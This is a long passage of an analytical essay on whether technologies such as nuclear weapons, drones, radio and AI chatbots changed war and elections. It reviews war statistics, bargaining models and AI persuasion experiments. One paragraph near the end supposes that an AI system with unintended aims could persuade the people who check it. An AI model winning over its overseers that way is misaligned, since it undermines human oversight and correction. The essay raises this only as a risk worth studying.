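Clauset tested the model on the Correlates of War, a standard academic dataset. It lists 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The largest is the Second World War, with about 16.6 million battle deaths. On average a new war began every 1.91 years, and the intervals were consistent with wars starting at random at a constant rate. The sizes of wars with more than about 7,000 deaths fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.53.

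Clauset then looked at the "long peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the period since 1945. Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, about one every thirteen years.

To find out whether luck could explain this, he simulated many histories in which the chance of a war being large never changed. He kept the real starting date of each war but gave it a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as the period from 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began. By this test, luck could explain both the world wars and the peace that followed, without any change in the underlying process.

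The figure of 62% slightly overstates the case for the model, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in 180 years. Someone who thinks the atomic bomb changed war expects the quiet stretch to begin at a particular date, which is less likely to happen by chance.

Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last before his test could distinguish it from chance. If large wars continued at the post-war rate, it would take about 100 years after 2003. If there were no more large wars, it would still have taken most of that time, and the war in Ukraine has since ruled out that scenario. If the process that produces wars has not changed, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43% in any century.

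He calls this stability a mystery, since population, trade, the number of states and weapons have all changed enormously. One of his suggestions is that opposite trends cancelled out, with Europe becoming more peaceful while wars spread in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Different technologies could also have had large effects that cancelled out, leaving the total steady. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that battle deaths have fallen partly because military medicine now saves many injured soldiers who would once have died.

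### Why a test can miss a real change

Suppose that very large wars used to begin once a decade on average, and that some invention halved the rate. Over the next sixty years, about three would begin instead of six. But the old rate would also produce three or fewer in sixty years about 15% of the time, so a count of three would not rule out luck by the usual 5% standard. Only a count of one or zero would meet that standard. Even at the new rate, that would happen only about 20% of the time, so the test would miss a real halving in about four cases out of five.

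*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, does this calculation properly for the wars since 1800. If wars of above-median size had become 30% less frequent after 1950, the test would have had less than an even chance of finding a statistically significant change. It would probably detect a fall of 40 or 50%, though even that becomes difficult for the very largest wars. Clauset acknowledges that having so few large wars weakens any test, and says only that any change cannot have been dramatic. But most people would call it dramatic if an invention prevented 30% of wars, even though a fall of that size could go undetected.

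### Studies that find a decline

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker popularised the idea that war is declining, arguing that nearly every kind of violence had fallen. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) had already found that the risk of dying in battle fell after the Second World War and again after the Cold War.

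Later studies used methods suited to heavy tails. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) also analysed 95 interstate wars, but modelled the whole range of sizes instead of concentrating on the largest. It found that wars had probably become smaller, with 1950 the most likely date of the change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used a method that divides the series wherever the wars on either side differ enough to justify a more complex model, without fixing the number or dates of the changes beforehand. It placed breaks at around 1910 and 1950, and possibly in the 1830s and in 1994. On this evidence, the period containing the world wars may have been unusual, and the peace since then may be partly a return to normal.

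Whether war has become less deadly depends largely on whether we measure total deaths or the risk to each person. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) examined 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. When he used total deaths, his estimated probability of a decline never rose above 37% when averaged over wars of all sizes. When he divided deaths by world population, it was at least 66% from 1947 onwards. Clauset objects to dividing by population because it assumes that extra people in Canada would make a war in Yemen bloodier. His objection is a good one if the question is whether states have become less inclined to fight. But world population grew about sixfold over the period, so a constant number of deaths meant far less danger to the average person.

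The choice of wars matters at least as much. Spagat and colleagues point out that before 1914, the Correlates of War dataset counts a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides. Its list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China until 1884, despite the Opium Wars. Leaving out so many colonial wars makes the nineteenth century look peaceful and hides any later improvement.

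A newer dataset, Project Mars, covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Up to 1950, these wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be less than 1 in 10,000. Among wars of above-median size, 28 began when about 40 were expected, and the probability of that shortfall arising by chance is roughly 3%. For much larger wars, the evidence is ambiguous.

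This is the best evidence for a decline, but it concerns the number of conventional wars more than the danger of a very large one. The decline may also have little to do with technology. Spagat and colleagues mention the end of colonial rule and United Nations peacekeeping, among other causes.

### Braumoeller's reply

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, wrote *Only the Dead* (2019) partly to answer Pinker. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had hoped to find that Pinker was right. He looked for three kinds of decline in war and found only one, at the end of the Cold War. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the rate at which states started conflicts, leaving aside the world wars, roughly quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Braumoeller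 found no significant change in how deadly wars were.

He was most worried about escalation. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to its combatants as the First World War. With 50 wars a century, the chance that one of them would kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle was about 13%. Leaders escalate because they dislike losing, and each step can seem sensible at the time.

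Pinker replied in National Geographic that Braumoeller had counted trivial incidents alongside real wars. The United States' cruise missile strike on Sudan in 1998, for instance, was far less likely to escalate than its invasion of Iraq in 2003. Pinker is right that the risks differed, but his objection applies to Braumoeller's count of conflicts and does not explain why the wars that did start were no less deadly than before. Fazal's review of the dispute, *Is war in decline* (2025), concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945 but that war in general has not necessarily done so.

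The latest figures have made optimism harder. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts fighting that involves at least one government and kills 25 or more people in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Thirteen of them were wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. About 244,600 people died in organised violence of all kinds, which made 2025 the second bloodiest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. (Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, puts the total above 255,000 from the same programme's data.)

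The eight conflicts between states differed greatly in scale. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists both the Russian invasion of Ukraine and border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia. The Ukraine war killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all battle deaths. There are also more than twice as many states as in 1946, so more governments can go to war. Organised violence killed about three in every 100,000 people in 2025, a small fraction of the rate during the world wars.

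Nothing in these totals shows that technology caused the rise. The largest increase was in the killing of civilians, mostly in Sudan, where paramilitary fighters massacred people after capturing the city of El Fasher. Therese Pettersson, who leads the Uppsala project, told Bartlett that conflicts between states had been increasing for a decade and that no single policy or leader could explain the rise. The figures are grim but within the historical range.

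### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the technology most likely to have broken the pattern. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was more than a thousand times as powerful as any earlier bomb, one of the largest sudden jumps researchers have measured in the history of technology. The United States and the Soviet Union then spent four decades as enemies without openly fighting each other.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that nuclear weapons marked a break with earlier warfare. In the past, a country generally had to defeat its enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's society, so a strong army offered protection. That protection disappears once both sides have nuclear weapons that can survive a surprise attack, because the side that is winning can still lose all its cities within hours. Jervis expected leaders in that position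 to avoid war with each other, have fewer serious crises, and gain little from having more warheads than their rivals. Kenneth Waltz had gone further in 1981, arguing that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world safer. He thought even a small arsenal would deter an attacker, who could never be sure of destroying every warhead.

Bloch had also believed that the prospect of ruin would stop governments from fighting, and he was wrong. Jervis's supporters can answer that ruin in 1914 was slow and uncertain, so a general could hope to win before it came, and several countries did survive the war as winners. Nuclear war would ruin the winner too, and quickly.

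John Mueller argued in a 1988 article, "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons", that the superpowers would have kept the peace without them. Both had come out of the Second World War with much to lose, both remembered what it had cost, and Soviet leaders put more faith in revolution abroad than in invading the West. Mueller wrote that a fall from a fiftieth-floor window is more horrible to contemplate than one from the fifth floor, but that people content with their lives will avoid both. The obvious objection is that Europeans in 1939 remembered the First World War and still went to war. Mueller answered that hardly anyone in Europe wanted another war except Hitler, who was unusually determined and skilful. If that is true, the peace Mueller describes could depend on who is in power.

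In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press accept that nuclear weapons deter attacks, but deny that they ended the old competition for power. The superpowers spent huge sums on missiles accurate enough to destroy each other's missiles, because neither trusted the nuclear stalemate to last. If it had been secure, they could have stopped building weapons and worried less about allies and territory. Lieber and Press think the mistrust was reasonable. They calculated in 2006 that a surprise American strike could probably have destroyed Russia's entire long-range arsenal, and they expect better sensors to make weapons harder to hide. Jervis had known about the arms race, but thought that American planners misunderstood their own situation.

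Lieber and Press describe how governments behaved more accurately than Jervis does, but this does not refute his main point, because states can remain rivals and still stop fighting each other directly.

The date of the break is not enough to show whether nuclear weapons caused it. A break around 1950 fits the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, but it fits the Korean War just as well, and Spagat and colleagues prefer that explanation. In Korea each side tried to take over the other's half of the country, and both attempts ended in disaster. They think this showed that bold attempts to change borders were too dangerous. Fagan and colleagues mention an earlier analysis by Nils Lid Hjort that placed the break in 1965, by which time the superpowers were acquiring missiles that could survive a first strike.

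Nuclear weapons have not protected their owners from every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in 1999 and again in 2025. These wars stayed limited, as Jervis would expect, but so did most wars before 1945.

### The American monopoly

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical case to one state holding a decisive technological lead, yet it achieved little. It reassured western Europeans while most American troops went home, and it may have made Stalin more careful, since his forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin during the blockade of 1948–49. But it did not prevent the blockade, get Soviet troops out of eastern Europe, stop the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, or save the Chinese Nationalists from defeat.

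One reason is that the American arsenal was small, with about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 in the middle of 1948. The bombers the United States sent to Britain during the Berlin crisis could not carry atomic bombs. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

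The American lead also ended sooner than Washington expected. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next month, having built it with help from spies.

The case counts against the idea that whoever first gets a powerful new weapon will dominate the world. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the lead were larger. A government with a thousand bombs, reliable means of delivering them and fewer scruples might have used those four years to stop any rival from ever getting one.

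### Would unmanned forces make war cheaper to start?

Nuclear weapons increased the harm that a country risks by going to war. Drones and robots might reduce it, because a government that sends machines puts fewer of its own people in danger, and many critics fear that this will make leaders more willing to fight. A model in the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" helps to show when that would happen.

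Fearon asked why countries fight at all, since war destroys things that both sides value and some peaceful settlement should always be better for both. Suppose that countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1, that A would have a 60% chance of winning a war for all of it, and that fighting would destroy things worth 0.1 to each side. War is then worth 0.5 to A (0.6 minus 0.1) and 0.3 to B (0.4 minus 0.1). A will accept any share of at least 0.5, and B will let A have up to 0.7, so any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. If the destruction falls to 0.02 for each side, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62.

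When war takes fewer lives and less money, fewer settlements are better for both sides than fighting, but some still are, so this alone is no reason to fight. In Fearon's account, governments fight because one side has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it, or because neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. Both problems are more likely to lead to war when the expected losses are small. Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, but thought these less important.

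The first factor is information. B offers A a share of 0.6, but A knows that its real chance of winning is 65%. If war costs A 0.1, fighting is worth 0.55 to it, so it accepts the offer. If war costs A 0.02, fighting is worth 0.63, so it attacks. The same small misjudgement by B leads to war only at the lower cost.

Trust breaks down most easily when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A has a 65% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 55% chance if B does. The table also covers this case and one in which only A has cheap unmanned forces.

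| Situation | Least that A will accept | Most that B will concede | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs each side 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| War costs each side 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| War costs A 0.02 and B 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Striking first helps, and war costs each side 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Striking first helps, and war costs each side 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.57 | None |

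Two countries can live with a modest advantage for the attacker if both would lose a lot in a war, but if they would lose little, the same advantage leaves no way of dividing what they dispute that both prefer to attacking. Unmanned forces are therefore most dangerous if they reduce the losses from war and also favour surprise attacks, for example by letting the attacker destroy the other side's machines on the ground.

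When only A has such forces, there is still plenty of room for a deal, but A will no longer accept less than 0.58. The new technology may then lead weaker countries to give up more in peace deals without changing the number of wars.

The costs in Fearon's model include everything a country loses in a war, not only soldiers' lives, measured against the value of what is in dispute. A government whose robots do all its fighting can still lose power stations, trade and cities, and an enemy without robots has a strong reason to attack those instead. In the model, governments do the bargaining, but the calculation would be the same if an AI system negotiated for one of them.

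### Drones and escalation

In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) tested what happens when governments can use drones in place of aircraft with crews. He expected leaders to use force more often because they would risk no pilots. But he also expected each use of force to be less likely to escalate, because a country that loses a drone has no deaths to avenge, and because drones can gather information that allows more careful decisions.

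He ran survey experiments on members of the public and military personnel, as well as experimental wargames with military players. In some scenarios the aircraft had a crew, and in others it was a drone. Participants had to decide whether to begin an operation, how to respond when an enemy shot down one of their aircraft, and what to do about a foreign aircraft that entered their airspace. The results, along with historical studies of American and Israeli drones, strongly supported the theory. People were more willing to begin operations when they could use drones, and they retaliated less when they lost a drone than when they lost a crewed aircraft.

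His most striking example comes from the Turkish border with Syria. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied losing anything. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia responded by bombarding Turkish-backed rebels, bombing a Turkish supply convoy, sending warships and imposing sanctions. The United States behaved similarly in the Cold War. It usually refused to acknowledge lost drones, even when its enemies displayed the wreckage, but it mobilised large forces after North Korea shot down a Navy reconnaissance plane in 1969.

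The two Turkish incidents differed in more than the pilot's death, because a state can also deny owning a drone more easily than a crewed jet. Deniability cannot explain the American response in June 2019, when the United States openly admitted that Iran had shot down one of its large surveillance drones. President Trump approved air strikes in reply and then cancelled them, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This supports Lin-Greenberg, though it also shows that the loss of a drone can come close to starting a battle.

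His findings apply best to small confrontations in which the drone is the only casualty. They apply much less to attacks in which a large unmanned force kills people, because the other side will want revenge whether or not the attacker had a crew. Even in small confrontations, the two effects work in opposite directions. If drones doubled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each would escalate, the number of serious wars would stay the same.

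In Richardson's terms, drones would then raise the rate at which wars begin but make the tail of large wars thinner. Suppose they doubled the rate and raised the exponent from 1.5 to 1.7. The share of wars that grew to a hundred times the minimum size would fall from 10% to about 4%, so there would be about a fifth fewer wars that large. With the same doubling but an exponent of only 1.6, there would be about a quarter more. Existing datasets contain too few wars to distinguish an exponent of 1.6 from one of 1.7.

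## What have new media done to politics, and is AI following the same course?

Elections give better evidence of what a technology did than wars do, because a country votes in thousands of places at once and a new medium reaches some of them earlier or more clearly than others. Economists have used these differences to measure how much radio and the mobile internet changed votes, and in one case how many people took part in mass killing. (Printing, the older example that people usually mention, had its greatest effects on religion.)

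### Radio in Germany

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) studied German radio, whose political content changed twice in four years. Until 1929, stations mostly broadcast music, literature and lectures. The government then added political news that favoured itself, and refused airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933, five weeks before an election, and took control of the stations.

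The researchers estimated signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and poor reception. In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2% of the vote, and would have won about 22.3% without radio. In March 1933 they won 43.9%, and would have won about 41.0% without radio. Radio hurt the Nazis while their opponents ran it and helped them once they ran it themselves. Reception made no difference to voting before the stations carried political news, so it is unlikely that places with radio simply had different politics.

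The Nazi party grew from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while radio stations were hostile to it, and Hitler became chancellor before he controlled any of them. This is evidence against the claim, made by propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels in August 1933, that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio.

Radio may still have mattered in March 1933. The Nazis and their nationalist allies together won just under 52% of the vote, with the allies contributing about 8%. Losing 2.9 points to other parties would have left them about a point short of half. But the police were already arresting Communist leaders, and Hitler probably would not have given up office over one point.

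Once the dictatorship was secure, its broadcasts had opposite effects in different places. Adena and colleagues looked at how many Jews the authorities deported before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them, and at antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. In towns with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers traced as far back as the Black Death pogroms, radio increased both the deportations and the letters. It reduced them in towns that had a sizeable Jewish community and no such history.

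### Father Coughlin

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from the outskirts of Detroit, was for a time the most powerful political voice on American radio, with almost 30 million weekly listeners in the mid-1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt at first, but by 1936 he was denouncing the president and had helped found a third party. His later broadcasts were openly antisemitic and sympathetic to fascism.

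The economist Tianyi Wang describes his study of Coughlin in the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021). He calculated how strongly each county received the stations that carried the priest, and compared similar counties whose reception differed because of hills in the signal's path. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 percentage points. Stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect.

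Wang also calculated that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of the listeners who would not otherwise have acted as he urged. Researchers have put this persuasion rate at about 11% for Fox News, and most other estimates for news media lie between 6 and 20%.

Coughlin took votes from Roosevelt but could not build a party to rival the established ones. Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states in 1936, and the candidate of Coughlin's party won less than 2% of the vote. Coughlin's influence outlasted his broadcasts, which American broadcasters moved to end in 1939. The same difference in exposure cost Roosevelt about three points in the elections of 1940 and 1944. Wang estimates that if exposure had been one standard deviation higher across the country, Roosevelt would have lost thirteen more states in 1944, and the presidency.

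### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called for the extermination of the Tutsi and sometimes told listeners where to find particular people. An international tribunal later convicted its founders, and many writers have treated the station as a main cause of the genocide.

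Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence in Rwanda's genocide was caused by the radio station RTLM. Rwanda is so hilly that reception varied from village to village more or less by chance. He compared reception in each village with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence there. Of about 509,000 people prosecuted in all, he attributed the violence of about 51,000, or 10%, to the station. Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours could receive RTLM. This indirect effect accounted for about 16,000 militia members, compared with 6,000 whom the broadcasts influenced directly. He found no effect from another station, which did not incite genocide.

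Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception in a village is a poor guide to who was listening. People in the region carried radios to work, and Rwandan fields often lay on slopes where the signal was better. They also listened in bars and at neighbours' houses. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that knowing a village's reception did not help to predict the number of prosecutions there, when tested on data held back from the model.

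These objections make the figure of 10% less certain, but they do not show that it is too high. Random errors about who was listening would normally make the effect of radio look smaller than it was, although errors related to the terrain could distort it in either direction. A factor that caused a tenth of the violence might improve predictions too little to notice, so the prediction test is not decisive.

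The political scientist Scott Straus disputes the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he points out that some of the earliest killing happened in the highest and most mountainous prefectures, where reception should have been worst. The tribunal's judgment listed only about ten cases in which an attack followed a broadcast that named a person or place. Most of the 210 perpetrators Straus interviewed had joined in because local people recruited them. He calls the effect of radio "marginal but real".

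His conclusion is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's than it sounds. Both describe a genocide that officials and militias organised face to face, with radio drawing in a minority of participants. If that minority was a tenth, it would be about 50,000 people.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

On the internet, unlike on radio, no single speaker controls what people find. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary browsing and video. They used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to track how opinion changed in each region as coverage arrived.

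In an average region, 3G reached another 39% of the population over the decade, and confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51%. The result held when the researchers checked it using lightning, which damages equipment and so slows the building of networks for reasons unrelated to politics. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

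The content people found online seems to have mattered more than 3G itself. 3G had no effect on approval of the government in countries that censored the internet, while approval rose in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland. After the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, people with 3G coverage became more likely than others to think their government was corrupt.

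Guriev and colleagues then examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. A decade of 3G expansion lowered the vote share of governing parties by 4.7 points and raised that of right-wing populists by 4.6 and left-wing populists by 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing. News of corruption should help any opposition party, so it cannot explain why only the populists gained, and the researchers leave that question open. Populists who got into government also lost votes because of 3G.

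### Who wins, and how fast

In all these cases, a new medium strengthened or weakened one side in an existing quarrel. German antisemitism, the conflict between Hutu and Tutsi, and corrupt government were all older than the technology that spread news of them. Most of the measured changes in votes were between two and five points, which is enough to decide a close election but far too little to explain how the Nazis rose from 2.6%. The change could be quick, taking five weeks in Germany.

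This supports the continuity claim about motives and actors. It is much less reassuring about institutions, because a small shift in votes can have permanent effects if the winners mean to abolish elections. By the summer of 1933 the Nazis had banned every other party. A forecast in 1928 that German parties would start using microphones but otherwise compete as before would have been right for less than five years.

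The studies also miss changes that affect the whole country at once, because they compare places with more exposure to places with less. If radio made good speakers more likely to become party leaders, for example, towns without a signal would have had the same leaders as towns with one.

### Experiments with AI persuasion

Researchers can study AI more directly than radio, by randomly assigning people to talk to it. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation in which a model argued for one side. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

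When the models were told to rely on facts and evidence, talking to them moved people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. When the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, the shift was 8.3 points. Talking to a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42% of one model's effect remained.

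Giving AI models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person added less than half a point, although many people had expected AI to persuade this way. Size also had only a moderate effect, with ten times the computing power in training adding an estimated 1.6 points. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. This technology is cheap to copy, unlike a national radio network in 1933, so one party would struggle to keep it from the others.

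Opinions on policy are easier to change than support for a presidential candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Among about 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The corresponding shifts were around 10 points in Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100). Even the American effect was larger than researchers usually find for television advertising.

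These experiments did not show whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The researchers also tested an AI limited to the debaters' message length and writing speed.

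| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | Lead of the unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

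The bottom row of the table shows that the AI's lead in these conversations came from producing more material, faster, which looks like the most familiar form of mechanisation. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When it had to work at their pace, it did no better than the coached debaters.

### From the laboratory to an election

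A ten-point shift in someone's opinion does not mean a ten-point shift in an election. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects might not carry over to real politics. The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas a campaign has to get voters' attention first. And they heard from only one side. In an election both parties can use the same models, much as every major army had tanks by 1942.

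A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. To use invented figures, suppose it changes the votes of 4% of the people who talk to it, and 40% of that effect lasts until election day. If a campaign got one voter in twenty to talk to it, fewer than one vote in a thousand would change. But if half the electorate regularly discussed politics with an assistant that leaned the same way, the effect would have no time to fade, and about 2% of votes would change, which is close to what Coughlin or Nazi radio achieved.

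The second case is more worrying because the audience already exists. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September, that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Some of them talk to its models about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that such conversations can change people's views. A party that releases its own chatbot adds one more voice to the many that voters already hear. A company or government that slanted a popular assistant would be in the position of the German government in 1930 or 1933, except that each conversation is private, so opponents could not hear what voters were being told. Competing assistants would limit the damage, as long as the same people did not control them all.

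### AI in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI-made advertising on a large scale. They spent $187 million promoting it, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90% of these advertisements.

Some campaigns used AI for routine work, such as replacing stock footage. Others made deepfakes, including a monologue that a Senate candidate in Texas never delivered. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose that AI was used.

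The Democrats nevertheless won both houses of Congress by wide margins, as the law firm WilmerHale records in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). AI advertising did not win the election for the side that used it most. It may still have had some effect, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and the Republicans might have lost more without it. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar districts that saw different amounts of the advertising, as Wang did for Coughlin.

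An AI-made video is also a poor test of the experiments' findings, because the largest effects were in conversation. The video is a fixed message, like any other television advertisement, and AI mainly makes it cheaper to produce or to fake. Campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters, but spending on advertisements does not show how often they do so, or with what result.

### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

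Foreign governments have put AI to similarly traditional uses. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, with local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

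Most of this resembles Soviet disinformation. In 1983 the KGB planted a letter in an Indian newspaper claiming that the United States had created AIDS, and the story later spread around the world. Like the KGB, the recent operators borrowed the credibility of an institution that readers trusted. AI saved them the work of writing, but the comments, which relied on it most, apparently had the smallest effect.

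However, OpenAI can describe only campaigns that use its own models and that it catches. Competent operators could run a freely available model on their own computers, where no company would see them. The published cases may therefore make AI-assisted propaganda look clumsier than it is.

### A medium that answers back

A chatbot may be better compared to a canvasser on the doorstep than to radio. Coughlin gave the same speech to millions of people and could not hear their objections, whereas a chatbot can respond to each person's. Political parties have always relied on canvassers, but AI changes the price. A party could soon afford to offer every voter a chatbot more persuasive than a world-champion debater, when no party could have afforded even the debater.

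AI's ability to talk back may also remove one of radio's limits. Nazi broadcasts backfired in unsympathetic towns. In the 2026 experiments, by contrast, AI had its largest advantage over human persuaders among people who initially opposed the position being argued. It brought 48% of them to support that position, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of humans. The comparison with radio is not quite fair, because the experiments concerned British policy questions, and few people hold such views as deeply as they hold an ethnic or religious loyalty. The small shifts among American voters suggest that AI meets the same resistance when people care a great deal about the answer.

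Chatbots also differ from radio in who chooses the words. Coughlin decided what to say, and his transmitters sent it out unaltered. A campaign that uses a chatbot decides only what it wants voters to believe, and the chatbot chooses the arguments for each voter. The results are not always what the campaign intended. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai were troubled that the models in Lin's study made false claims even when instructed to stay truthful, and that the errors were uneven.

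In every experiment the researchers told the AI which side to take, and in the Russian and Iranian campaigns the operators did. The work is divided the same way in an autonomous weapon, where a person sets the aim and a machine selects the targets. By the first of the four tests of a break, this still counts as continuity.

For the same reason, none of this evidence covers an AI system that pursued political aims of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a system with aims its developers did not intend could win over the people responsible for checking it. Their experiments suggest that it would be good at this, at least in writing, but do not show how likely it is to try. The history of radio can help predict what would happen if someone seized control of a popular assistant, but not what would happen if an assistant took sides by itself, because radio stations have always had people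 in charge.

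## What have new technologies done to religion, and what is AI doing to it?

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and the western Church split about seventy years later. Many people, starting with Martin Luther, have connected the two events. *What is an Incunabulum?* quotes Luther calling printing God's "highest and ultimate gift of grace". If he was right about its importance, printing helped to break up the most powerful institution in Europe, which counts against the view that institutions absorb new machines and carry on as before.

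### Printing and the Reformation

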